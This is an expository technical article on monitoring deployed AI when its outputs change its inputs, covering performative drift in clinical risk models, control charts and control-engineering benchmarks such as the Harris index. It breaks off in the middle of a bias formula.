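# Monitoring deployed AI when its outputs shape its inputs: benchmarks for telling degradation from environment change

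## What a feedback loop does to a performance score

People who run a deployed AI system monitor it by comparing its outputs with what later happens, so that they notice when it stops working well. Hospitals do this with models that forecast a patient's risk, and software firms do it with agents that write code. The comparison is simple when the outputs do not affect the outcomes, as with a rain forecast. But hospitals and firms usually deploy AI to change something, so the performance score reflects both the quality of the system and what people did because of it.

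Suppose a hospital model puts a patient's risk of a dangerous fall in blood pressure at 40%. Doctors see the forecast and treat the patient, which cuts the risk to 20%. For 1,000 such patients, the model predicts 400 events but the hospital records 200. The forecasts look twice as high as they should be, even though each correctly gave the patient's risk without treatment. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in a model that warns of low blood pressure within six hours in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, fewer patients deteriorate, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Models that prompt the most effective treatments may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

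### Loops, controllers and plants

The hospital and its model form a closed loop, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs. In an open loop, they do not. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the online companion to a control-engineering textbook, describes a loop as closed when two systems are connected in a cycle and open when that connection is broken. Here, one is the deployed system, which consists of the model and its prompts, tools, memory and serving software. The other is the environment, which is everything outside the deployed system that supplies its inputs and determines its outcomes. For the hospital model, the environment includes the patients, the doctors and the drugs on the ward.

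Control engineers have their own words for the parts of a closed loop. The controller is the device that acts, the plant is the process it acts on, and a disturbance is an outside influence on the plant that the controller did not cause. A thermostat is a controller, the heated room is its plant, and a cold night is a disturbance. These terms carry over fairly well to AI, where a deployed system is the controller and its environment is the plant. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto note in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, that they write "agent" and "environment" where engineers would write "controller" and "plant".

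The boundary between the system and its environment is partly a choice, according to the same chapter, and for a coding agent that choice affects how a decline in its work is classified. The file of notes that the agent keeps as its memory belongs to the deployed system, so if bad notes pile up and the agent's work suffers, the system has changed. The source code that it commits to a customer's repository belongs to the environment, so a buildup of bad code counts as environment change.

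A thermostat is meant to change the temperature, so engineers grade it on how close the room stays to the target, not on whether it forecast the temperature correctly. Hospitals commonly grade a risk model on its forecasts, even while its use is changing the outcomes it forecasts.

### Four causes of a changed score

A score can move because the deployed system changed, through an update, a fault or a new setting. It can also move because the environment changed. That change is called intrinsic drift if it would have happened without the system, and performative drift if the system's own outputs caused it. Finally, a score can move because the measurement changed, meaning that somebody now counts or grades outcomes differently while the system and the environment stay the same. The table gives an invented example of each of these four causes for the hospital's classifier and for a coding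 agent.

| Cause | Risk model: 1,000 patients with a 40% forecast, 200 events | Coding agent: share of its changes that pass review falls from 80% to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| System change | After a software update the model misreads a laboratory unit and gives 40% to patients whose real risk is 20% | The provider swaps in a smaller model, which makes more mistakes on the same tasks |
| Intrinsic drift | Doctors start giving every patient a new drug, whatever the forecast, and it halves the risk | Customers move to an unfamiliar programming framework for their own reasons |
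| Performative drift | Doctors treat patients because of the forecast, and the treatment halves the risk | The agent's earlier code has filled the repository with near-duplicate functions, which make later tasks harder |
| Changed measurement | The hospital adopts a narrower definition of the event, and half the former cases no longer count | The automated reviewer receives a stricter instruction |

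In the hospital column, all four histories produce the same record of 200 events where the forecasts implied 400, but they call for different responses. The misread unit is a fault in the deployed system and needs a repair. With the new drug, the software still works correctly, but the learned model no longer fits and needs refitting. Both are degradation, in different senses. When doctors treat because of the forecast, there is no degradation in either sense, since the model is still right about what would happen without the treatment. A narrower definition of the event does not affect the model.

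These causes occur in practice, sometimes together. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* reports a retest of an international tool that forecasts the course of IgA nephropathy, a kidney disease. The tool overestimated risk for patients in its intermediate and higher risk groups. This is intrinsic drift, because new drugs had improved the outlook, but a successful warning model would produce a calibration plot of the same shape.

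*Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects published cases in which researchers investigated why forecasts were poor. One model of seven-year risk for heart and metabolic disease, built on data from 1989 to 2005, forecast too many cases when researchers applied it to a cohort from 2004 to 2012. The paper gives two explanations: more people were taking statins and blood-pressure drugs, and the two studies defined cardiovascular disease differently. The first is a change in the environment and the second is a change in measurement, and the size of the error does not show how much each contributed.

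Measurement is a larger worry for systems that write text, because the grader is often another model, called an AI judge, that scores their output against written criteria. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, products that draft a doctor's notes. Changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A vendor can also update the model underneath a judge without changing the product's name, so an operator may not know that the judge has changed.

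### Performative drift in symbols

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, give the distinction between the two kinds of drift a compact form. Let X stand for the inputs, Y for the outcomes, and P(Xₜ, Yₜ) for their joint distribution at time t. Drift of any kind means that this distribution differs between one time and another. Drift is performative when the next distribution depends on the model now deployed, θₜ:

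P(Xₜ₊₁, Yₜ₊₁) ~ D(𝒫 | θₜ)

Here 𝒫 is the set of all possible joint distributions and D describes which of them is likely to come next. The formula leaves room for intrinsic drift to act at the same time, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, argue that real shifts are rarely purely one kind or the other. They write the data distribution under a model θ as a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

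The term D(θ) is the environment's response to the model, Pₜ is a part that changes for reasons unrelated to the model, and αₜ, between 0 and 1, sets their relative weight. At αₜ = 0 the data depend on the model alone, and at αₜ = 1 the model has no influence.

The trouble for monitoring is that an operator who runs one model sees only the mixture, and only for that model. Suppose the event rate among a hospital's high-risk patients was 40% in the year before it introduced a model and 20% in the year after. Write R₀(none) for the first rate and R₁(θ) for the second. The change splits into two parts:

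R₁(θ) − R₀(none) = [R₁(θ) − R₁(none)] + [R₁(none) − R₀(none)]

The first bracket is the model's effect and the second is intrinsic drift. Both contain R₁(none), the rate the hospital would have had in the second year without the model, which nobody observed. If that rate would have been 40%, the model caused the whole change; if 30%, half of it; and if 20%, none of it. The rate can be estimated experimentally with a hold-out group, meaning cases kept from the system's influence. Estimating it from ordinary records requires assumptions.

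### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling loops

The hospital example is a self-defeating (or "self-negating") loop, in which acting on a forecast makes the forecast event less likely. In a self-fulfilling loop, acting on the forecast makes the event more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a clinical example of each. When a model forecasts a high risk of readmission, the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays at home. When a model forecasts a high risk of death, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. Loops can also change the inputs. Gower-Winter and colleagues define the two loops by whether cases resembling the one just predicted become more or less common afterwards. For example, they become less common when fraudsters change their methods to get past a detector.

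A self-fulfilling loop is the more dangerous kind for monitoring because it makes the model look more accurate than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical rule that withholds ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, from patients whose forecast survival is below 10%. Patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant get a forecast of 9%. They go without ECMO and die, which seems to confirm the forecast, and a model retrained on those deaths would forecast zero survival for such patients.

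van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, worked out when this happens. In their leading example, also hypothetical, a cancer centre that used to offer palliative radiotherapy to everyone decides to reserve it for patients with the longest forecast survival. The model ranks patients by tumour growth, and those with fast-growing tumours lose the treatment. Fast-growing tumours happen to respond best to radiation. Survival in that group falls, the gap between the two groups widens, and the model separates long survivors from short ones better than before. Its score rises because it did harm.

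They also proved a result about calibration, the match between forecast and observed rates. In their deliberately simple setting, doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and now treat patients whose forecast lies above a threshold. A model that was well calibrated before deployment stays so afterwards only if, for every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or it has no effect. This is because a forecast that matched a group's event rate before deployment can match it afterwards only if the rate stayed the same, and the rate changes whenever doctors change a treatment that works. So in that setting, a model that is perfectly calibrated before and after deployment has not changed any treatment decision that affected outcomes. A steady score can therefore be a sign that a model is useless, though most monitoring plans treat it as good news.

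The direction of the error also depends on the measure. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a hospital readmission model whose high-risk predictions prompt follow-up appointments. The model's positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who return to hospital) comes out too low and its negative predictive value (the share of unflagged patients who do not return) too high, so dashboards tracking the two measures could move in opposite directions.

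### What an alarm establishes

Common monitoring rules make no reference to causes. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for medical AI, gives the standard form. Choose a performance measure m, compute it for the model f on recent labelled data Dₜ and on the original validation data, and declare degradation when

m(f; Dₜ) < m(f; D_val) − δ

for some chosen margin δ. With calibration as the measure, every row of the hospital column above can set off this rule, and the rule calls each of them degradation.

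Drift detectors, which compare recent data with older data and signal a difference, have the same limitation. They use the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes, where changes with different origins can look alike, as Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. In one of their examples, patients with severe disease are both more likely to get a treatment and less likely to recover. If the share of severe cases changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before. (Barboza and colleagues use "endogenous drift" for a change in how one variable in the data affects another, whereas Lee and Zrnic use "endogenous" for shifts that the model causes.) Gower-Winter and colleagues say that existing detectors cannot separate performative from intrinsic drift, which is why their own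 detector, CheckerBoard, deliberately alters some predictions.

Misjudging why a score changed leads to the wrong remedy. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) warns that continual retraining, the usual response to drift, may fail when the model itself causes the drift. Swaminathan and colleagues recommend that investigators look for the cause before recalibrating. This seems right, but it requires clinical knowledge and data that a monitoring team may not have.

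Many methods for raising alarms are based on the control chart, which comes from factories. NIST's *What are Control Charts?* explains that the chart plots a quality measure over time, with a centre line at the mean of the undisturbed process and a limit on either side. American practice usually puts the limits three standard deviations from the centre. A point outside the limits prompts a search for a cause. In the version that Feng and colleagues use for AI, a running statistic Ĉ(t) summarises the evidence of change up to time t, and the alarm sounds when Ĉ(t) first exceeds a limit h(t). Until then the process counts as "in control".

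A control chart's false-alarm rate and detection delay describe how well it works. The false-alarm rate is how often the chart signals when nothing has changed. For a stable, normally distributed measure with three-sigma limits, each point has a 0.0027 chance of falling outside the limits, so *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a guide to statistical process control, puts the average wait for a false alarm at about 370 points. That is about a year at one point a day, but a team watching a hundred independent charts should expect a false alarm roughly every four days. The detection delay is how long the chart takes to signal after a real change, and it is shorter for larger changes. Under the same conditions, a lasting shift of three standard deviations takes two points to detect on average, and a shift of one standard deviation takes about 44. Widening the limits to four standard deviations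 reduces false alarms to about one in 16,000 points, but detecting the smaller shift then takes about 740 points on average.

When doctors treat the patients a model flags, they create a feedback loop. The outcomes of untreated patients still show whether the forecasts were right, but these patients are no longer representative, and the mix changes as doctors come to trust the model more or less. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) warn that a monitoring chart that ignores this can give too many false alarms or take too long to detect a decline. They also show that a chart of calibration among untreated patients remains valid if either treatment depends only on the forecast and other recorded facts, or the bias from selective treatment stays constant over time. When they applied their method to a fixed model that predicts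 nausea after surgery, the alarm sounded during the COVID-19 pandemic. The alarm shows when the change happened, but not whether it was in the patients, their care or the record-keeping.

In the hospital example, a chart of forecasts against outcomes would correctly raise an alarm, because the relation between the two did change. But the hospital would be wrong to take the alarm as proof that the model was failing and switch the model off. An operator therefore also needs to know which of the four causes can be separated from the others, from what data, and under what assumptions.

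## Theory: scoring a running controller against the best it could do

Factory engineers have faced part of this problem for decades. A refinery or paper mill runs thousands of feedback loops. Each loop holds a temperature, flow or level near its target while raw materials, weather and neighbouring equipment disturb it. If a tank level starts to swing more widely, the controller may have got worse or the disturbances may have grown, and an engineer has little time to find out which. In *Control System Performance Monitoring*, Dumont, Kammer and colleagues (2002) estimate that a typical plant has 2,000 to 4,000 loops and that one engineer is responsible for about 400. Auditing a loop by hand takes about two hours, so checking all 400 once would take twenty working weeks. In studies that Desborough and Miller cite, only about a third of industrial controllers performed acceptably.

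One automatic score for a controller is the variance of its output, which measures how widely the output swings around its target. But variance also rises when disturbances grow, which can make a good controller look bad. Engineers therefore divide it by the variance that the best possible controller would have left under the same disturbances. This ratio of actual to reference performance is called a benchmark index. In *Assessment of control loop performance*, Harris (1989) showed how to estimate the reference variance from ordinary operating records, and the index is now named after him.

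### Why the delay sets a floor

In most loops there is a delay between an action and its first effect. Hot water, for instance, has to travel down a pipe before it warms the thermometer at the far end. Suppose the delay lasts k sampling periods, and let yₜ be the deviation of the output from its target in period t. The disturbance consists of random shocks. The shock aₜ arrives in period t and could not have been predicted from earlier periods. Shocks are independent, with mean zero and variance σₐ², but the effect of each may last into later periods.

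If the process and the controller are both linear and unchanging, the output is a weighted sum of the current shock and all earlier ones:

yₜ = aₜ + f₁aₜ₋₁ + f₂aₜ₋₂ + …

The weights 1, f₁, f₂ and so on form the closed-loop impulse response. They trace what one shock of size 1 does to the output, period by period, while the controller works against it. Because the shocks are independent, their variances add up:

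σ_y² = σₐ²(1 + f₁² + f₂² + …)

A controller can change only some of these weights. The output in period t is the disturbance in that period plus the effect of actions taken in period t − k or earlier. Those actions could respond only to shocks that had arrived by then. The controller therefore cannot offset the k most recent shocks, and their weights 1, f₁, …, fₖ₋₁ depend only on the disturbance. All later weights depend on the controller, the plant and the disturbance.

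The best a controller can do is bring every later weight to zero, so that each shock disappears as soon as the first correction can arrive. This is minimum variance control, which Karl Åström worked out in the 1960s. It leaves a variance of

σ_mv² = σₐ²(1 + f₁² + … + fₖ₋₁²)

The Harris index compares the actual variance with this floor. Here it is the ratio σ_y²/σ_mv², which equals 1 for a perfect controller and has no upper limit. Many authors invert the ratio, so that 1 is best and 0 is worst, and some then subtract the result from 1, so that 0 is best. Readers comparing published scores have to check which version each author uses.

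Harris and Seppala explain in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques* that neither retuning nor a more sophisticated linear controller can get below the floor with the same actuator and control interval. If a loop is already at the floor and its product still varies too much, the process is at fault, and engineers have to shorten the delay or change the disturbances.

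### Estimating the floor from ordinary records

The engineer starts with a record of the output during normal operation and fits a time-series model, which predicts each value from earlier ones. The prediction errors estimate the shocks, and their variance estimates σₐ². The fitted model also gives the impulse response. If the fit is yₜ = 0.8yₜ₋₁ + aₜ, for example, a shock of 1 leaves 0.8 after one period and 0.64 after two. The engineer squares the first k weights of this response, adds them, and multiplies the sum by the shock variance.

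The only fact this procedure needs from outside the record is the delay. It doesn't need a model of the plant or the controller's settings, because those affect only the later weights, and the floor is calculated from the early ones, which the disturbance alone determines. It also doesn't need an experiment. Harris and Seppala point out that an engineer could find the floor by deliberately perturbing the process to identify a full model, but this is laborious, interferes with production, and may give a wrong answer if the disturbance changes in the meantime.

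*Controller Performance Assessment in Set Point Tracking and Regulatory Control* (Thornhill, Huang and Shah, 2003) does the calculation a second way. It fits a model that forecasts the output k periods ahead from its own past, and takes the variance of the forecast errors as the floor. This version makes it easier to see what the index measures, because if anyone can forecast a deviation k periods ahead, a better controller could have forecast it too and cancelled it in time. Under minimum variance control nothing forecastable is left, so outputs k or more periods apart are uncorrelated. Engineers can quickly test for this before they calculate any ratio.

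### A worked example

For example, a loop might have a delay of two periods, a shock variance of 1 and the impulse response 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2, then zero. The controller cannot change the first two weights, so the minimum variance is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. The actual variance is the sum of all five squares, 2.20. The ratio is 2.20/1.64 = 1.34, so the output's variance is 34% higher than it would be under the best controller.

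The table adds two changes to this loop. In one, the variance of the shocks doubles, and in the other, the controller removes the shocks more slowly.

| Case | Response to one shock | Shock variance | Minimum variance | Actual variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loop | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 1 | 1.64 | 2.20 | 1.34 |
| Larger shocks | 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 2 | 3.28 | 4.40 | 1.34 |
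| Slower recovery | 1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 1 | 1.64 | 3.28 | 2.00 |

An engineer who watched only the variance would worry most about the loop with larger shocks, where it is 4.40, although that loop's controller is as good as before. The ratio stays at 1.34 for that loop and rises to 2.00 for the controller that did get worse. So the index can distinguish degradation from this one kind of environment change.

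In the same example, using the wrong delay would change the ratio. If the engineer thought the delay was three periods, the floor would rise to 2.00 and the ratio would fall to 1.10. If the engineer thought it was one period, the ratio would be 2.20. Dumont and colleagues say that engineers don't need to know the delay very accurately in practice, which is easier to accept for long delays than for a two-period delay. They recommend estimating the delay automatically from the data just after someone changes the target, when the controller makes a large move whose effect is easy to time.

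### When the disturbance changes its character

Disturbances can change in duration as well as size. If they start to last longer, the ratio can change even though nobody has touched the controller.

Suppose that a fraction φ of each disturbance survives from one period to the next, so that dₜ = φdₜ₋₁ + aₜ, and that the delay is again two periods. At φ = 0.8, 64% of today's disturbance will still be there in two periods. The ideal controller therefore works out the current disturbance, by subtracting the effect of its own earlier actions from the output, and sends a correction that cancels 64% of it. The output is then

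yₜ = dₜ − 0.64dₜ₋₂

The impulse response is 1, 0.8 and then zero, and the ratio is exactly 1.

If φ rises to 0.95 and the controller stays the same, about 90% of a disturbance survives for two periods, but the controller still cancels only 64%. The response becomes 1, 0.95, 0.26, 0.25, 0.24, then decays slowly. The floor rises to 1.90 and the actual variance to 2.61, a ratio of 1.37. Shorter-lived disturbances also raise the ratio. At φ = 0.5, the controller overcorrects and the ratio is 1.16.

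This is intrinsic drift, like the new drug in the hospital example, and it has made the controller's assumption about persistence outdated. A controller fault can produce the same score. If φ stays at 0.8 and a fault cuts the correction from 64% to 17%, the ratio is also 1.37.

In this example, an engineer who keeps the early weights as well as the ratio could tell the two histories apart. The early weights depend only on the disturbance, so f₁ stays at 0.8 after the fault but moves to 0.95 when the disturbance changes. This check doesn't work when the delay is one period, because the only early weight is then the 1 at the start, which never changes. It also can't detect changes in the disturbance that show up only in the later weights.

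Thornhill and colleagues showed how the disturbance affects a controller's score, using a real stirred tank at the University of Alberta. The controller held the water level steady, and its settings stayed the same throughout. Compressed air bubbling through the tank made the level reading jump at random, while the flow of cold water fluctuated regularly, with a cycle of about 40 samples. The researchers recorded both disturbances and fed them into a simulation of the tank in different proportions. On their scale, where 1 is best, the controller scored 0.93 with the bubbles alone, 0.62 with an equal mix and 0.002 with the water flow alone. In runs on the tank itself, it scored 0.85 with bubbles and 0.03 with a magnified version of the flow disturbance.

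The very low scores are correct by the index's definition. A regular wave is easy to forecast, so a controller designed for that wave could cancel nearly all of it, and the floor is close to zero. The tank's controller was an ordinary one that reacts to current and accumulated past error, and it wasn't designed for that wave. A score of 0.002 therefore reflects the disturbance more than how well the controller was tuned.

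Production data from the Eastman Chemical Company showed the same thing. A sticking valve had caused an oscillation that spread through a plant. After the valve was repaired, the scores of three loops rose from 0.21 to 0.66, from 0.63 to 0.96 and from 0.03 to 0.32, while two others hardly changed. To help engineers recognise such cases, Thornhill and colleagues propose correlating the control error with its change since the previous reading. The correlation is 1/√2 (about 0.71) for pure noise and close to zero for a slow regular wave. They treat the error as mainly random if the correlation is above 0.41.

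A controller's score also depends on its task. Temperature controllers that scored between 0.91 and 0.99 when holding a steady target scored between 0.41 and 0.76 when following a target that jumped. Thornhill and colleagues found no relation between a controller's two scores and concluded that each task needs its own benchmark.

Xu (2007), in *Assessment of Control System Performance*, considers loops in which the disturbance keeps changing, for example because the grade of the raw material changes for a while. The controller usually stays fixed, and engineers often make it more cautious so that it can cope with every disturbance. Comparing it with a separate ideal for each disturbance is unfair, because no single controller could match them all. Xu's benchmark is instead the best that a fixed controller could achieve across the whole set, found by minimising either a weighted sum of the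 variances or the largest of them. In the example above, a controller that cancels 85% of each disturbance would score 1.07 at φ = 0.8 and 1.01 at φ = 0.95. Neither score is perfect, but this controller may be the better choice if both kinds of disturbance occur.

### Objections to minimum variance as a target

Most critics accept the arithmetic but object to the target, which real controllers often cannot reach or should not try to reach. *HVAC Control Loop Performance Assessment* (O'Neill, Li and Williams, 2016), a review of 34 indices for heating and ventilation systems, summarises three complaints by the engineer Hugo: a minimum variance controller may act too aggressively, its design assumes a linear process with known parameters, and it needs an explicit model of disturbances that nobody knows in practice. Aggressive action also wears out valves, because it constantly moves them by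 large amounts. If the valve counts as part of the plant, that wear is a form of performative drift.

Dumont and colleagues call the comparison "overly pessimistic". It does not account for limits on how far an actuator can move, or for processes that first respond in the wrong direction and so cannot reach the floor with a stable controller. They object mainly that it does not account for the structure of the controller in use. Most factory controllers are of a simple standard type with two or three adjustable settings, and even the best settings may leave the variance well above the floor. An engineer needs a model of the process to find out how well the standard type could do. Huang, in *Multivariate Statistical Methods For Control Loop Performance Assessment*, states that a controller that looks poor beside minimum variance control is therefore not necessarily a poor controller.

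Engineers can interpret a ratio near 1 with more confidence than a high one. A ratio near 1 means that retuning would improve little. A high ratio should be investigated, but the cause may be a limit that no controller could overcome. A US patent, *Performance assessment of model predictive controllers*, raises this objection for controllers that choose their actions by forecasting with a built-in model. Such a controller can score badly even if its model is exact and its actions are unrestricted, because its designers chose a different assumption about disturbances. The index also does not show whether the tuning or the model is at fault, which is what the engineer wants to know.

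The equation for the loop stops holding when the controller reaches a hard limit, such as a fully open valve. Harris and Seppala say that engineers can still estimate the floor if they include the controller's actions in the time-series model and record when the limits applied. They also warn that the argument about early weights can fail for nonlinear processes, where the results hold only near one operating point. This restriction matters for any attempt to apply the index to an AI agent.

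Oscillation can distort the score in either direction. In the Alberta tank, an outside oscillation gave an unchanged controller a very poor score. Ingimundarson, in *Performance Monitoring of PI Controllers Using a Synthetic Gradient*, reports the opposite error, citing work by Alexander Horch in which methods of this kind failed to show poor performance in oscillating loops. Dumont and colleagues consider the index invalid whenever a loop oscillates, and want engineers to test for oscillation first. Finding an oscillation does not identify its cause, which may be a badly tuned controller, friction in a valve or a disturbance from elsewhere.

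The index is also only an estimate, and single estimates vary a lot. In *On Evaluating Control Performance on Large Data Sets*, Horch and Heiber collected about 20 minutes of data a day from 20 loops in a pulp mill for more than a year, which gave 424 sets. For one loop, the daily index ranged over the full scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that averages over many sets are very useful but that a single reading can mislead.

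The other problem is that the measurement can change. To save space, plant archives often store a value only when it has moved by some minimum amount, and fill the gaps with straight lines. Dumont and colleagues compared raw and archived data from the same loop over the same period. The plots looked alike, but the variance of the control error was 32.15 in the raw data and 53.85 in the archived data. An engineer whose plant switched to such an archive would see the variance rise by two thirds even though the loop was running as before.

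### Easier and richer benchmarks

One reply to the complaint about unreachable targets is to keep the method and relax the target. Horch and Isaksson, in *A modified index for control performance assessment*, let the effect of a shock fade gradually after the delay instead of requiring it to vanish at once. The user chooses a decay factor μ between 0 and 1, and the reference variance becomes

σ_bench² = σ_mv² + σₐ²fₖ₋₁²μ²/(1 − μ²)

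According to Dumont and colleagues, Horch considers μ = 0.5 reasonable in most situations. In the worked example, the permitted response is then 1, 0.8, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and so on. The reference rises from 1.64 to 1.85, so the original loop scores 1.19 instead of 1.34. A controller can now score below 1, which means it beats the chosen target. The relaxed reference still uses only the early weights and a number the user picks, so it needs no plant model.

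A related method extends the horizon, so that shocks count against the controller only after the delay plus a few extra periods. This reduces the need to know the delay exactly, but the extra weights depend on the controller, so the reference is no longer the same for every controller that might run the loop. Harris and Seppala mention advice to calculate the index with and without the extension, because having both makes many diagnostic problems clearer. Other engineers specify the target directly, for instance as the time within which a disturbance should settle.

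The historical benchmark compares present performance with performance in a past period that engineers considered good, and doesn't use the theory. O'Neill and colleagues reproduce a comparison of seven benchmarks in which this one needs the least computation. It is also the closest to what operators of AI systems usually do, which is to compare this month's accuracy with the accuracy at launch. The next table applies three benchmarks to the worked example, with the original loop as the good period.

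| Benchmark | Original loop | Larger shocks | Slower recovery | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum variance | 1.34 | 1.34 | 2.00 | The delay |
| Relaxed, μ = 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.77 | The delay and a chosen decay |
| Historical variance | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.49 | A good past period |

The historical benchmark gives the larger alarm for the loop whose controller is fine. It has the same weakness as plain variance, because its reference comes from a time when the disturbances were smaller. The other two benchmarks take their reference from the same weeks as the performance being assessed, so the reference grows with the disturbances. But an engineer can use a historical benchmark with any measure of success, including cost, and not just variance.

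For engineers who care about effort as well as accuracy, Shah, Patwardhan and Huang, in *Multivariate Controller Performance Analysis*, describe a trade-off curve. It comes from minimising

J(λ) = E(y²) + λE(u²)

where E(y²) is the average squared deviation of the output, E(u²) does the same for the controller's actions, and λ sets the price of acting. Each value of λ gives one point on the curve, and no linear controller can operate below it. An engineer can then read off how much the output could improve with no extra effort, or how much effort the controller could save with no loss of accuracy. Minimum variance control is the special case in which effort is free.

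Shah and colleagues also describe a benchmark for controllers that plan with a model. At each step, the controller predicts the cost of its planned actions, and the engineer compares this prediction with the actual cost. A gap can indicate model-plant mismatch, where the controller's model no longer describes the process. The comparison does not show how far the controller is from the best possible performance, because a controller that predicts a high cost can match its prediction and still perform poorly.

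Scoring control loops one at a time can mislead when the loops affect each other. In a simulated distillation column, Shah and colleagues found that one loop performed well and another poorly. They suggest that the good loop may have scored well by passing disturbances to the other. A multivariate version of the Harris index scores all the outputs together, but it must replace the single delay with a matrix describing how quickly each input can affect each combination of outputs. Engineers generally cannot work out this matrix from the individual delays. They need part of the plant's impulse response, and according to Harris and Seppala, the method for estimating it from a running plant requires excitation, a small test signal added to the controller's actions.

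Shah and colleagues lacked that information when they studied two interacting loops, for pressure and water level, at the oil-sands company Syncrude Canada. They assumed that the only delay was the one sampling introduces and obtained a joint score of 0.022, where 1 is best. They did not rely on that score because they did not know the true delays. Instead, they plotted how long disturbances lasted, which was about 50 samples, or four minutes, and found that both loops oscillated at the same frequency, so they judged the control poor and suggested that one controller for both loops might do much better.

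Computing the trade-off curve and the limits for a given type of controller also requires a plant model. Engineers would like to estimate this model from ordinary records too, but in those records every controller action is a response to earlier disturbances.

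## Theory: why feedback biases estimates made from ordinary records

A thermostat turns the heating up when the room gets cold. Its records therefore show the most heating in the coldest hours, and someone who had never seen a heater might conclude that heaters cool rooms. Similarly, if a hospital gives sicker patients more fluid, its records will show that patients who got more fluid did worse. In both cases the action was a response to an existing problem, but a simple comparison makes it look like the cause.

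This error is feedback-induced bias. *Estimating Closed-Loop Multiple-Input Single-Output Dynamic Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2026) explains that part of the disturbance in a closed loop is predictable from the recorded inputs, so an analyst may wrongly attribute that part to the process. The Harris index avoids this bias because it doesn't estimate the effects of actions, but an engineer who wants a plant model has to estimate them.

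Engineers often can't remove this bias by switching off the controller and experimenting on the process alone. Enqvist gives three reasons in *Modeling and Learning for Dynamical Systems Lecture 10*: the process may be unstable without control, the experiment may cost too much, or the feedback may be an inherent part of the system. Doctors' reactions to a forecast are an example of inherent feedback.

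### A regression that describes the controller

Suppose that each unit of an action u raises an outcome y by g units, and that a disturbance v also moves the outcome:

y = gu + v

The controller pushes against the outcome with strength K. The action also contains some variation r that is independent of the disturbance, perhaps because an operator changes the target or adds a test signal:

u = r − Ky

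Each equation contains the other's left-hand side. Solving them together gives

y = (gr + v)/(1 + gK)

u = (r − Kv)/(1 + gK)

The action contains the term −Kv, so it is correlated with the disturbance. A regression of y on u divides their covariance by the variance of u. The factor (1 + gK)² cancels, which leaves

slope = (g var(r) − K var(v)) / (var(r) + K² var(v))

Suppose the true effect g is 2, K = 1 and var(v) = 1. If var(r) = 9, the slope is 1.7, which is 15% too low. If var(r) = 1, the slope is 0.5. If var(r) = 0.5, the slope is zero, and an analyst would conclude that the action has no effect. With no independent variation (var(r) = 0), the slope is −1, which has the wrong sign.

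That last value is −1/K, which depends only on the controller. When r is zero, every point in the record lies on the line u = −Ky, so the regression recovers the controller's rule with the axes swapped. More data doesn't help, because the formula does not contain the sample size. *Adaptive Control* (Landau, Lozano and colleagues, 2011) derives the equivalent result for processes with memory, where the estimated plant approaches the negative inverse of the controller as noise comes to dominate the independent signal.

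Engineers often do this calculation separately for slow and fast swings, a method called spectral analysis, and the same formula then holds at each frequency. (Enqvist's slide on spectral analysis has a minus sign in the denominator. The input spectrum on an earlier slide implies a plus, as does the algebra above.)

For monitoring, the slope has a further defect. It can move when the action's effect has not changed, and stay still when it has.

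| Change to the loop | True effect | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| None: K = 1, var(r) = 9, var(v) = 1 | 2 | 1.70 |
| Disturbances grow to var(v) = 9 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Independent variation shrinks to var(r) = 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Controller reacts twice as strongly, K = 2 | 2 | 1.23 |
| Action loses half its effect | 1 | 0.80 |
| No independent variation | 2 | −1.00 |
| No independent variation, and action loses half its effect | 1 | −1.00 |

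An operator watching this slope would be more alarmed by larger disturbances than by an action that had lost half its effect. In a loop with no independent variation, the operator would miss that loss entirely.

### Why the noise model matters

In many loops an action takes at least one period to affect the outcome, and this delay can remove the bias. Suppose yₜ = guₜ₋₁ + vₜ, where the disturbance vₜ is independent across periods. Yesterday's action responded to yesterday's disturbance, which is unrelated to today's, so an ordinary regression of today's outcome on yesterday's action estimates g correctly.

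If disturbances persist, the bias comes back, because yesterday's action is then correlated with the part of the disturbance that remains today. With g = 1, K = 0.5, and 80% of each disturbance carrying over to the next period, the regression estimates g as 0.81 when the independent variation has the same variance as the disturbance, and as −1 when there is no independent variation.

The analyst can correct this by modelling the persistence too. The direct prediction-error method fits a plant model and a noise model together, choosing the pair that best forecasts each outcome from earlier actions and outcomes. It treats the record as if there were no feedback. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, studied which factors drive its error. Enqvist gives the resulting formula for the bias B at one frequency, written here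 with the shock variance σₐ² from the Harris index:

|B|² = (σₐ²/Φ_u) × (Φ_fb/Φ_u) × |H₀ − H|²

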